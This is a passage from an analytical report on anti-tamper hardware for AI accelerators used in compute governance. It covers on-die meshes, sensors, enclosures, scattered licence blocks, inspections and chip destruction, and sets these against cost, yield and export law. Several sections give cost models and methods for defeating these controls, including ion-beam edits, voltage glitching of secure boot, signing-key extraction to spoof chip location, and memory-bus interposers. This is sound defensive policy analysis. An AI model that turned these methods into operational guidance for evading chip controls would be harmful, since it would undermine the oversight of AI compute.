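| A separate job on each chip | $10 | $400,000 |

For a single large job, the interruption costs more than the chip, so resetting a chip is not much cheaper than destroying it. Where chips work separately, a reset costs almost nothing. False alarms at this rate would be a small expense, since even the largest figure in the table is 0.035% of the cluster's $4 billion purchase price.

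The calculation assumes that the alarms are independent, but a fault in the power supply or cooling can affect every chip in a hall at once. If 10,000 chips reset in response, the operator loses some work, but if they destroy themselves, the loss is $400 million. Operators would need a strong reason to install chips that could do this, and insurers might be even more reluctant to cover them. Petrie and Aarne also warn that, in a system with several security processors, someone could use a single compromised one to sabotage the chips.

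One suggestion is to let many sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable the alarm at a single point. This makes false alarms more frequent. Requiring two sensors to agree would make false alarms much rarer, but only if the sensors don't react to the same harmless event. That requirement would also let through an attack that only one sensor detects.

An alarm can erase only the chip's keys instead of destroying the chip. If the manufacturer can load new keys after inspecting it, a false alarm means a few weeks' delay and some shipping costs. Petrie and Aarne want permanent disablement for agreements about future use, because an owner who openly breaks such an agreement won't care about a failed inspection. One of their methods uses antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage permanently closes. The designer would scatter thousands or millions of them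 across the chip, and triggering them would make it useless for good.

Proving a low false-alarm rate would be expensive. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 chip-years, a manufacturer would have to run 30,000 chips for a year without a single false alarm. It would probably rely instead on accelerated tests and on sensors that at first report alarms without acting on them.

### Yield, testing and repair

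Some dies always leave the factory with defects. If a defect hits one of an accelerator's many processing cores, the manufacturer can switch off that core and still sell the chip. The manufacturer can't handle a broken mesh wire the same way, because the break looks exactly like an attack.

If defects fall at random, the share of chips without a broken mesh is:

Y = e^(−A × D)

A is the area of the mesh and D is the number of harmful defects per unit of area. If the mesh layer has one such defect per 100 square centimetres, a mesh over the whole 814-square-millimetre die would spoil about 8% of the chips, while a mesh over a 1-square-millimetre module would spoil 0.01%. With a tenth as many defects, the whole-die mesh would still spoil 0.8%. Chipmakers keep their defect rates secret, so the rates here are assumed and the results only show how strongly the loss depends on area. The wide wires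 of the top layers should have fewer breaks than fine ones.

The manufacturer could save some of these chips by recording the broken wires and configuring the comparator to ignore them. This would leave places where an attacker can cut without setting off the alarm, and the record would become a target too.

Every protected chip also needs extra tests before sale. The factory has to check the mesh and may have to calibrate the sensors one chip at a time, as with Weiner and colleagues' second probe detector. It can't test a destructive response on a chip it wants to sell, so it has to test samples and assume the rest behave the same way. Accelerators run hot for years, and their sensors have to stay within their limits as the transistors age.

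A shield also obstructs the manufacturer's own engineers, who use ion beams and infrared light as well. They could build the first prototypes without a shield, but a chip that fails at a customer's site would have one. A secret way to turn the shield off would help an attacker who discovered it as much as it would help the engineers.

On-die defences don't make everyday repairs much harder, because technicians can replace a failed module without touching the die. They sometimes have to remove the cooler, which might destroy a shield that forms part of the joint between the chip and the cooler, but a shield bonded permanently to the silicon should survive.

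Repairs are a greater problem for a sealed enclosure around many chips. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open an enclosure after sealing it, but the chance of a failure inside rises with the number of chips. If 3% of accelerators fail each year, a rack of 72 has only an 11% chance of getting through the first year without a failure, and about 8 will have failed after four years. The operator could install spares for these in advance, which would add about 11% to the number of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne note that spares work better in NVIDIA's racks, where every chip connects to central switches, than in Google's grid-like networks, where a failed chip interferes with the routes between others.

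A sealed rack would also go against the market trend toward easier maintenance. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that NVIDIA advertises "zero downtime" maintenance for its new rack.

### How much extra cost is acceptable

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess, without survey data, that in typical scenarios buyers would accept security hardware that added 1–2% to a chip's cost. The limit might be 5% if buyers needed the hardware to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level support. For a $40,000 chip, these limits come to $400–800, $2,000 and $8,000.

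A mesh and sensors for the security module alone would probably meet the strictest limit. In the examples above, they take up at most 0.5% of the die, use hardly any of the metal that delivers power, need no extra cooling and spoil very few chips. There is also a design cost, for which nobody has published an estimate, but a manufacturer can spread it over a very large number of chips.

A shield over the whole die is harder to justify. A 4 °C temperature difference reduces the available power by 9%. Performance usually falls by less than power does, but the loss could still use up the whole 5% allowance, even before adding the price of the shield. Lost yield alone could push a whole-die mesh on the front over that limit. Both might fit within a 20% allowance, if someone had the authority to impose it.

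Buyers already give up some performance for security when they have a reason to. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance with its encryption and isolation features switched on. In the company's tests of one language model on a B300 system, the number of words processed per second fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. But these features protect the customer's own data, and the customer can switch them off. A shield meant to constrain the owner would be permanent, and the owner would be paying to protect somebody else's interests.

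### What the law requires

The 5% limit matters only if regulations require such hardware, and so far they apparently don't. The closest proposal in the United States is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. A House committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

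The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has diverted them illegally. The definition, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures and expressly includes periodic on-site audits, so a company could comply without changing the chip. The strictest option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), is for the chip to send signals that reveal its location. A mesh would make it harder to tamper with the circuits that produce these signals, but the definition doesn't require one.

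The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, has objected even to the tracking rules, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, had listed it among three chip bills likely to become part of the annual US defence bill. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip-export bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

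*Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that NVIDIA now requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its verification tool and accept on-site inspections. These measures don't add a mesh or tamper sensors to the chips either.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a certification for an accelerator's security processor, modelled on FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Certification would let buyers and regulators compare products, which is useful because makers of tamper-resistant hardware seldom explain how it works.

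### How long it would take

According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, the original version of the Chip Security Act would give the government a year to study stronger hardware mechanisms, including how well they resist tampering, how much they slow the chip and what it would cost to circumvent them on a large scale. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions anti-tamper features as one possibility and says the government could make such mechanisms mandatory within two years.

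Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding security hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. The new chips would then have to replace the old ones. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they calculate that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for the most advanced AI work 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one appears. The whole process would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer begins serious work on the hardware. If that work began in December 2026, the replacement would be complete between the summer of 2030 and late 2034.

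Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for sufficiently wide use. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Aarne also led the work behind the one Ansari cites. Both depend on how quickly AI companies keep buying new chips. Computing power has grown so fast that each new generation of chips soon provides more than all earlier generations combined. If purchases slow, older, unprotected chips will matter for longer.

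The estimates cover security hardware in general. A shield bonded to the back of the chip could take longer than a mesh over a small module because it changes the packaging and cooling as well as the circuits. AMD's schedule gives some idea of the time involved. It has more than a year between the announcement and the start of production for a smaller chip that shares most of its design with an existing product.

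Petrie and Aarne wanted protection in place by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data centre construction, so they looked closely at parts that other companies could make and fit to existing accelerators. An enclosure or a replacement network card can be added this way, but a mesh in the metal layers has to be built in when the chip is made.

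## How much protection AI accelerators would gain, and what else could provide it

A mesh on an accelerator is worth its cost only if it stops attacks that the chip is likely to face. A chip that enforces a rule on its own owner is especially hard to protect, because the owner can keep it on a bench for months and buy more samples to practise on. O'Gara and colleagues sort such attackers by how much they fear discovery. Some spend little and take great care to stay hidden, others spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and the most determined spend heavily and don't care if they are discovered.

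### What the attacker wants

An owner may want to run the chip beyond a usage limit or make it send false reports. A thief may want a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what it does. These aims differ greatly in how many chips the attacker has to break:

| Aim | Chips to break | What a mesh or sensor can protect |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a model | One | The keys that decrypt the model |
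| Fake the location of chips | One for each hidden chip | The chip's signing key |
| Join clusters that should stay separate | A few | The circuits that check each connection |
| Escape a usage limit | Every chip in use | The circuits that check the licence |

A mesh is best suited to protecting the signing key, because the key is small and never has to leave the security module. O'Gara and colleagues describe how an owner who extracts the key could load it onto a second chip. The second chip would then answer location checks from a permitted country while the first one works somewhere else. Each chip has its own key, so the owner has to repeat the extraction for every chip they want to hide.

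An attacker may need only one signing key to steal a model. Customers send their models to machines that can prove they are genuine, so an attacker with a real key could pass off an unprotected computer as a protected accelerator and receive the model.

The weights are harder to protect. The module can guard the key that decrypts them, but the processing cores compute with the decrypted weights, and those cores fill most of the die. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI models, calls for accelerators that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. A mesh over the module alone would not provide that protection.

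A usage limit has a different weak point. The module decides whether the chip may run, but a wire has to carry that decision to the cores. If the wire extends beyond the mesh, an attacker can edit it there without touching the module, much as they can edit a mesh's alarm line.

The owner may not need an ion beam. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on secure boot, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the signature. Like other glitch attacks, it is easy to repeat once someone has worked out the timing, so it is much more practical than ion beam edits for thousands of chips. Good glitch detectors may therefore protect an accelerator better than a mesh.

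Limits on cluster size are also vulnerable because groups of chips can train a model on separate data and exchange only averaged results. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could pass these averages between clusters that are supposed to stay separate.

### Signals that leave the die

A mesh on a die cannot protect a signal after it leaves the die. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a recent example called TEE.fail. The attacker places a small piece of hardware between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard, and also compromises the server's operating system. The attack takes three minutes and defeats the latest protected computing modes from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

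A related attack, Battering RAM, works on Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop the attack, says that someone with access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, can carry it out without leaving a trace. The university adds that the weakness has no easy fix because it lies in the hardware's architecture.

An accelerator's own memory is harder to tap this way because it sits in the same package as the die. But the package still contains connections that a mesh on one die can't cover. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) considers physical attacks realistic for AI systems built from several small dies, or chiplets. It also warns that a single security chiplet can monitor the others only to a limited extent.

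Encryption is the better remedy for these connections, and NVIDIA's newest racks already encrypt the links between chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate what this would take if an H100 used its ordinary arithmetic circuits for the work:

| Data to encrypt | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|
| Connection to the main processor | 0.5% |
| Links to other accelerators | 3% |
| Connection to its own memory | 11% |

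Dedicated encryption circuits should reduce this overhead, but encrypting memory traffic would probably still add more of it than encrypting traffic between chips, because an accelerator exchanges far more data with its memory than with other chips. Encryption also depends on keys inside the die, which makes those keys a more valuable target.

### Companies, criminal groups and states

Ansari objects to calling hardware simply "tamper-proof" and groups attackers by their resources. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly look for weak firmware or disguise their workloads. Secure boot and signed firmware can stop much of this. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack selected chips with voltage glitches or infer secrets from their power consumption. States have laboratories that can edit circuits with an ion beam and reverse-engineer a whole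 chip.

Ansari argues that ion beam attacks don't scale, because editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. In this view, the more serious danger from states is a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, since it would reach every chip in a production run. A mesh would not protect against such a backdoor. Protection therefore has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and make tampering by states detectable.

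Classifying attackers by their means is useful, but it probably overstates how hard it is to get access to an ion beam. Tarnovsky ran a small consultancy, and the researchers who attacked chips from the back in 2013 used a ten-year-old machine. Their targets were much older and simpler than an accelerator, but a well-funded private group could rent the same machines as a state and hire experienced operators.

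### Editing 10,000 chips

Ansari gives no figures for the scaling argument, but an example can help test it. Suppose editing each accelerator takes 20 hours on an ion beam machine, machine time costs $200 an hour, and a chip costs $40,000. The editing time is the least certain of these assumptions, because there seems to be no published edit of a current accelerator.

Unlocking 10,000 chips would take 200,000 machine-hours, or about 23 machines running day and night for a year. With one operator per machine, each working 1,800 hours a year, the project would need about 110 operators. The machine time would cost $40 million, or $4,000 per chip.

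This is a tenth of the chips' price. If an hour of computing on one chip is worth $2, an unlocked chip earns back the $4,000 in 12 weeks. On these assumptions the edits are affordable, so calling them "economically implausible" is too strong. Hiring 110 skilled operators and keeping the project secret could be harder than paying for it. At 100,000 chips, the project would need about 230 machines and 1,100 operators, which only a state or a very large company could organise.

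So far the example assumes that every edit works. In practice some would fail, and a failure could ruin an expensive chip. The cost of each unlocked chip is then:

K = (m + (1 − p) × c) / p

Here m is the machine cost of one attempt, c is the price of a chip and p is the share of attempts that succeed. With the same prices as before, the results are:

| Attempts that succeed | Cost per unlocked chip |
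|---|---|
| 100% | $4,000 |
| 90% | $8,900 |
| 70% | $22,900 |
| 50% | $48,000 |
| 25% | $136,000 |

A mesh could therefore raise the attacker's costs in two ways. If it adds 20 hours to each edit and 90% still succeed, the cost per unlocked chip rises from $8,900 to $13,300. If it destroys the chip whenever the attacker makes a mistake, and this lowers the success rate to 50%, the cost rises to $48,000. A destructive alarm is much more effective on an accelerator than on a smartcard because accelerators are expensive. A large project could still afford to practice, though. Tarnovsky ruined about 80 chips before succeeding, and 80 accelerators would cost $3.2 million, or $320 for each of the 10,000 chips.

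An attacker's cost per chip is much lower if one secret unlocks every chip. Suppose extracting it takes 2,000 machine-hours, or $400,000. Spread over 10,000 chips, that is $40 per chip, and unlocking more chips costs nothing extra. A mesh that made extraction ten times as expensive would raise the cost to only $400 per chip.

Designers can avoid this by giving each chip a different secret, or by keeping the secret off the chip. If licences are digitally signed, the chip needs only a public key to check them, and the issuing authority keeps the private key. The attacker's best target may then be the authority. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

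Even if chips share no secret, an ion beam attack on a few of them could reveal a flaw that software can exploit on all of them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design of important circuits, so that a flaw found this way can be exploited on only some of the chips. They also point out that operators replace accelerators every few years, which limits how long an attack stays useful.

### Thousands of small security blocks

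*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* tries to make editing even a single chip impractical. Each of its scattered security blocks, up to 10,000 per chip, works independently:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, usually through the chip's owner.
2. The authority signs a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and increases its usage allowance.
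4. Each operation lowers the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops a small piece of logic that the chip needs, such as a switch that directs data.

The allowance also returns to zero when the chip loses power. An old licence won't work because it is tied to a different random number. With 128-bit numbers, the chance that a new number matches one from any of 36 trillion earlier licences is about 10⁻²⁵.

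Disabling 10,000 blocks on one chip, at an hour each, would take an ion beam machine nearly 14 months and cost $2 million. Even if each edit succeeded 99.9% of the time, the chance of all 10,000 succeeding would be about 1 in 22,000. The proposal also places the security transistors right beside the logic they control, so a careless edit damages both. Its main adversary, a secret private project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, could spend up to $100,000 on each. That is enough to defeat a single weak point but far too little for thousands of separate edits.

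The blocks would provide less protection if they share a weakness. A design error or a stolen signing key could let an attacker unlock all of them without editing the chip. Mixing several block designs would reduce the risk of a shared error. A workload might also bypass the protected logic, so designers would have to check that every path through the chip passes through several blocks.

One alternative design uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence must contain 50 of them, which the block chooses at random. After 100 licences, an attacker may know half of the bits. The paper estimates that guessing the unknown bits in a licence would take about a year with a one-second delay for each attempt.

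This estimate seems too high if the attacker can ask for a new selection each time. The attacker knows half of the bits and guesses half of the others correctly, so each bit is right with probability 3/4. The chance that all 50 are right is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At two seconds per attempt, one for the new selection and one for the check, success takes about 41 days on average. A little more storage would fix this, because storing 20,000 bits instead of 10,000 would raise the average to about 1,000 years.

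The size of the blocks is also disputed. The low estimate, about 0.5% of an H100, assumes 40,000 transistors in each block. Ansari thinks that number looks tight once designers add glitch detectors, cryptographic circuits that always take the same time, and random masking, which hides what the circuits are calculating. Smartcards and payment terminals devote considerable area to such protections.

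Ansari is probably right about the individual block, because checking signatures alone takes about 36,000 of the 40,000 transistors. But the main design stores no secret, so it needs masking much less than a smartcard does. It does need protection against glitches. Even if that protection tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would take up only 1.5% of the chip's transistors. Alternatively, the designer could use 3,000 of the larger blocks and stay within the original 0.5%, and 3,000 edits would still be far too many for an attacker.

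A version with stored secret keys would need masking, for which the paper cites a protected AES circuit of 20 square micrometres in a 40-nanometre process. That figure must be a mistake, because 20 square micrometres holds only a few dozen logic gates and even a very small AES circuit needs about two thousand. The total for that version is therefore unreliable.

A single module under a mesh is easier to test and fix during design, but scattered blocks resist edits better. A chip can use both, with the module managing keys and reports and the blocks enforcing the limit.

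### Secure enclosures

A secure enclosure surrounds a chip, a circuit board or a whole rack with a monitored boundary. Petrie and Aarne describe monitoring this boundary by measuring the capacitance of a wire that winds through the walls, or the resistance of a mesh. They also describe sending radio waves through the inside to detect changes in how they spread, which a hole or a metal probe would cause.

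An enclosure covers much more than a mesh on the die does, because it also surrounds the back of the chip, its memory and the connections on the board. An attacker who wants to tap a memory slot or fit the chip into an ion beam machine has to get through the enclosure first, which makes the on-die defences a second barrier.

Companies already sell such products, although not for large AI clusters. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken the current ones, but an older IBM device had been broken. Private Machines' ENFORCER SRX1 is the first cloud-ready server with this rating, according to HashiCorp's partner listing *Private Machines*. The makers keep their designs secret, so it is hard to judge whether the protection would suit an accelerator.

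Cooling and repair are the main practical objections. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through without leaving a straight path for a tool. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. Nobody seems to have shown either arrangement protecting a modern AI rack.

Large enclosures also reduce the attacker's work per chip. If opening a rack of 72 accelerators without triggering an alarm takes 500 hours, that is about seven hours per chip. A small enclosure around each accelerator would make the attacker repeat the work for every chip, but each type of accelerator would need its own enclosure design. A larger wall also gives the attacker more places to look for a flaw.

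An enclosure can protect its contents without a battery if the system derives its decryption key from the enclosure's walls. Every wall has slightly different electrical properties, and a circuit can turn measurements of them into a secret number. Engineers call this a physical unclonable function. A hole changes the measurements, so the system can no longer produce the key that decrypts its data.

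This works well for data that exists only inside the enclosure, but less well for disabling a chip, which would require encrypting something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that one dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak the firmware and make every opened chip usable again. Producing the key can also take seconds, so an enclosure needs faster sensors to catch someone who breaks in while the system is running.

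### Tamper evidence and inspections

Countries that want to verify an agreement may only need to detect tampering, not prevent it. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking how a country has used its accelerators, as long as widespread tampering can't stay hidden. They suggest adapting seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. Ansari also uses nuclear inspections as the model for hardware agreements.

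Random inspections are good at finding widespread cheating. If a share f of the chips shows signs of tampering and inspectors check n of them, the chance of missing every one is:

P = (1 − f)ⁿ

In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a random check of 300 gives these results:

| Chips that the owner tampered with | Chance that inspectors find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 10 | 3% |

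To have a 95% chance of catching ten chips, inspectors would have to check about 26,000. Inspections therefore work well for enforcing a usage limit, because an owner has to defeat it on many chips to gain much. They offer little protection against stealing a model or building a bridge between clusters.

The figures in the table also depend on inspectors recognising every tampered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching an owner with 1,000 tampered chips falls to 78%. An ion beam edit inside a package is difficult to see, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that hidden changes are harder to find in complex chips. Inspectors could take a few chips apart, but destroying 300 would cost $12 million. A seal or an enclosure that shows damage on the outside is much cheaper to check.

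Seals can fail too. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but they think defeating seals on a large part of a data centre would be difficult to hide. They also warn that an owner could report a few tampered chips as lost. If 3% of 100,000 accelerators fail each year, an owner could easily hide 1,000 tampered chips among the 3,000 genuine failures. Inspectors would need a record of every chip and should ask to see the remains of broken ones.

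Defenses also need to cover attacks on the connections between chips. One such attack, Battering RAM, leaves no trace on the server, so inspecting the chips afterwards would not reveal it, but a camera or a tamper-evident seal on the server cabinet might.

### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

The right response to an alarm depends on what the attacker wants. Erasing the decryption keys may be enough to stop the theft of a model. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that the operator investigates if the signal stops and nobody puts a compromised chip back into service.

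An owner who wants unrestricted computing power may not mind losing the keys if the chip still works. Against such an owner, the tamper response has to disable the hardware. The chip could erase a key it needs to start, or settings its connections need to work, but an attacker who obtains copies of these can restore the chip. The scattered antifuses that Petrie and Aarne suggest are harder to reverse.

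Physically destroying the chip leaves the attacker with the least. O'Gara and colleagues list several ways to do this, including high voltage that breaks transistors and a thin layer of reactive material that damages the die with heat. The energy has to come from a battery or a charged capacitor inside the enclosure, because otherwise the attacker can switch off the power first. Chips may also need this protection during shipping, which O'Gara and colleagues compare to keeping goods refrigerated in transit.

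At least one group has tried destroying a real accelerator with commercial explosives. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), an abstract for a conference talk, describes the tests on NVIDIA's P100, an older data centre chip. Licensed specialists carried them out, with funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation. Of eight tests with different arrangements, four destroyed the chip. In one the chip came loose, and in the other three it survived or the result was unclear.

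Half of the tests failed to destroy the chip, although the abstract calls the method reliable and suitable for immediate deployment. The tests covered only the destruction. The explosive still has to be connected to a tamper detector and put in a container that makes it safe to ship and handle. Operators would need permits, trained staff and a plan for disposal.

False alarms would be more serious than with any other response. The ten false alarms a year in the earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster would cause ten accidental explosions in a building where people work. Antifuses can disable a chip without this danger, so they seem a much better choice for a data centre, even though manufacturers have to build them in from the start.

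### Whether a higher cost is enough

Petrie and Aarne argue that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made violations less attractive through short-notice inspections. This is a poor example because the treaty has no routine inspections and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

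A company that can buy a licence has little reason to spend $48,000 unlocking a $40,000 chip, and it risks prosecution if an employee reveals it. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests involved dozens of employees and came to light, and a project with more than a hundred ion beam operators would be harder to conceal.

This argument is less convincing for a state that can't buy the chips legally at any price. Such a state might be willing to pay $100,000 per chip, or $1 billion for 10,000 chips, and could keep hundreds of specialists working in secret. Petrie and Aarne concede that state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is difficult to estimate. The protection might add $1,000 to the cost of tampering with each chip, which would hardly slow a state down, or $1 million, which would make large-scale tampering extremely expensive.

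The cost per chip matters much less for model theft, because a state that spends $10 million to break one accelerator may gain a model that cost far more to train. Designers can still limit the damage by making each key useful for only a short time, and guarding the building may stop a thief from taking the chip to a laboratory.

Current research does little to establish what it would cost to attack a protected AI chip. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes monitors inside AI chips to detect attacks that flip stored bits, but its threat model excludes microprobing. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to test existing tamper protections on high-performance chips, and suggest starting with programmable chips if accelerator makers don't cooperate. Such tests would be most useful if the researchers reported their hours, their failures and the cost of repeating the attack on another chip.
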